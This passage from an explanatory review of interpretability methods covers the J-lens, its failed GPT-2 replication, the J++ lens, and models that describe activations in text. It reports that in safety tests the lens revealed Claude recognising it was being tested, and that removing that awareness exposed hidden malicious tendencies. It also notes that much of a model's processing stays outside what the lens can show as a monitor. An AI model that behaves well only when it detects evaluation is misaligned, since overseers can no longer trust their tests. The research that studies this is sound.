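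When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested.

The J-lens still relies on several assumptions from the usual scheme. It gives every token in the vocabulary one direction at each layer, and it maps activations to the final layer linearly. Its derivatives describe small changes, so it can be wrong about effects that level off, much as attribution patching can. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, many different sums of lens vectors could produce the same activation. The researchers therefore look for sums of only a few vectors with no negative strengths, as in an SAE. They call the set of such sums the J-space, and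 acknowledge that the limit on the number of vectors is somewhat arbitrary.

The method doesn't need a trained dictionary, and each of its directions comes with a word, so nobody has to guess what the direction means. It isn't meant to explain the whole activation. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, and concepts that take more than one token are hard to capture. The readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

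Researchers can test a lens reading by swapping an activation's components along two words' lens vectors. If the vectors for "France" and "Spain" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), an activation of (4, 1, 2) becomes (1, 4, 2). The part at right angles to both vectors, here the 2, stays the same. If the model uses this representation, its later reasoning should be about Spain.

Broader interventions suggest that the J-space matters for some kinds of thinking and not others. With the J-space suppressed, the model still writes fluently but struggles with complex internal reasoning. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a similar result when the model reads Spanish, where the intervention stops the model from reporting or reasoning flexibly about the language but leaves its automatic processing intact. In safety tests, removing the model's representations of being tested exposed hidden malicious tendencies.

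This is good evidence that the lens finds something the model uses. It is also a reason for caution about using the lens as a monitor, since a model can do a lot of processing that the lens does not show. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the J-space is significant but cautions against reading too much into explanations researchers devise after seeing the results.

The method may not work on every model. In *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did in all 11 layers tested. The J-lens ranked it below 1,000th in each of the first seven layers. The experiment used at most 150 text sequences to fit the lens, compared with Anthropic's 1,000 prompts, although increasing the number from 30 to 150 made almost no difference. GPT-2 is also far smaller than Sonnet 4.5 and may have no comparable J-space.

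*R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how derivatives pass backwards through the network, so that errors spread less. In October 2026, Anthropic published Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey's preliminary account of the J++ lens, which includes this change. The original lens weights all positions in the text equally, even though some produce very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and learns how to weight the groups, which mostly means discarding the bad ones. It also filters out irrelevant words.

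In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. It still uses one linear map per layer, so it still assumes that one map suits every context. Filtering can also make a list of words look more sensible without making it more faithful, so tests on known intermediate steps are more informative than how sensible the list looks.

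### Models that describe activations

Language models can also learn to describe activations in sentences. Barez and colleagues include LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to do this. *Activation Oracles* (December 2025) trains models to answer questions about their own activations. Anthropic has since trained Claude to translate its activations into text, using what it calls natural language autoencoders. These use text where an SAE uses latents.

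These readers don't require each concept to have a direction, or each activation to be a sparse sum. Their descriptions can also express relations and long phrases that no single token captures. Anyone using them still has to assume that the activations they receive contain the relevant information, and that the descriptions come from those activations rather than guesswork.

The second assumption is hard to verify because the reader can draw on its own knowledge. Suppose a model's activation represents Dallas, and we ask the reader which state the activation represents. The reader could answer "Texas" from its own knowledge of geography, even if the model had not yet inferred the state. Flexible probes have the same problem, but a language model can infer far more than a small probe can. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that readers can describe content the model never represented,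 and that researchers can't trace a description back to the part of the activation that caused it.

Researchers could also intervene on the activation by removing the information about Texas while keeping the information about Dallas, then ask the reader again. If it still answers "Texas", it is probably inferring the state from Dallas. However, this check requires a way to isolate Texas in the activation, so it relies on the assumptions about features that the reader was supposed to avoid.

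With an autoencoder, researchers could instead test the description by changing "Texas" to "California", turning the edited text back into an activation and putting that activation into the original model. If the model then names Sacramento as the capital, the description has captured something the model uses. But the rebuilt activation may differ from the original in other ways, so researchers would also need to rebuild the activation from the unedited text and confirm that the model still answers "Austin".
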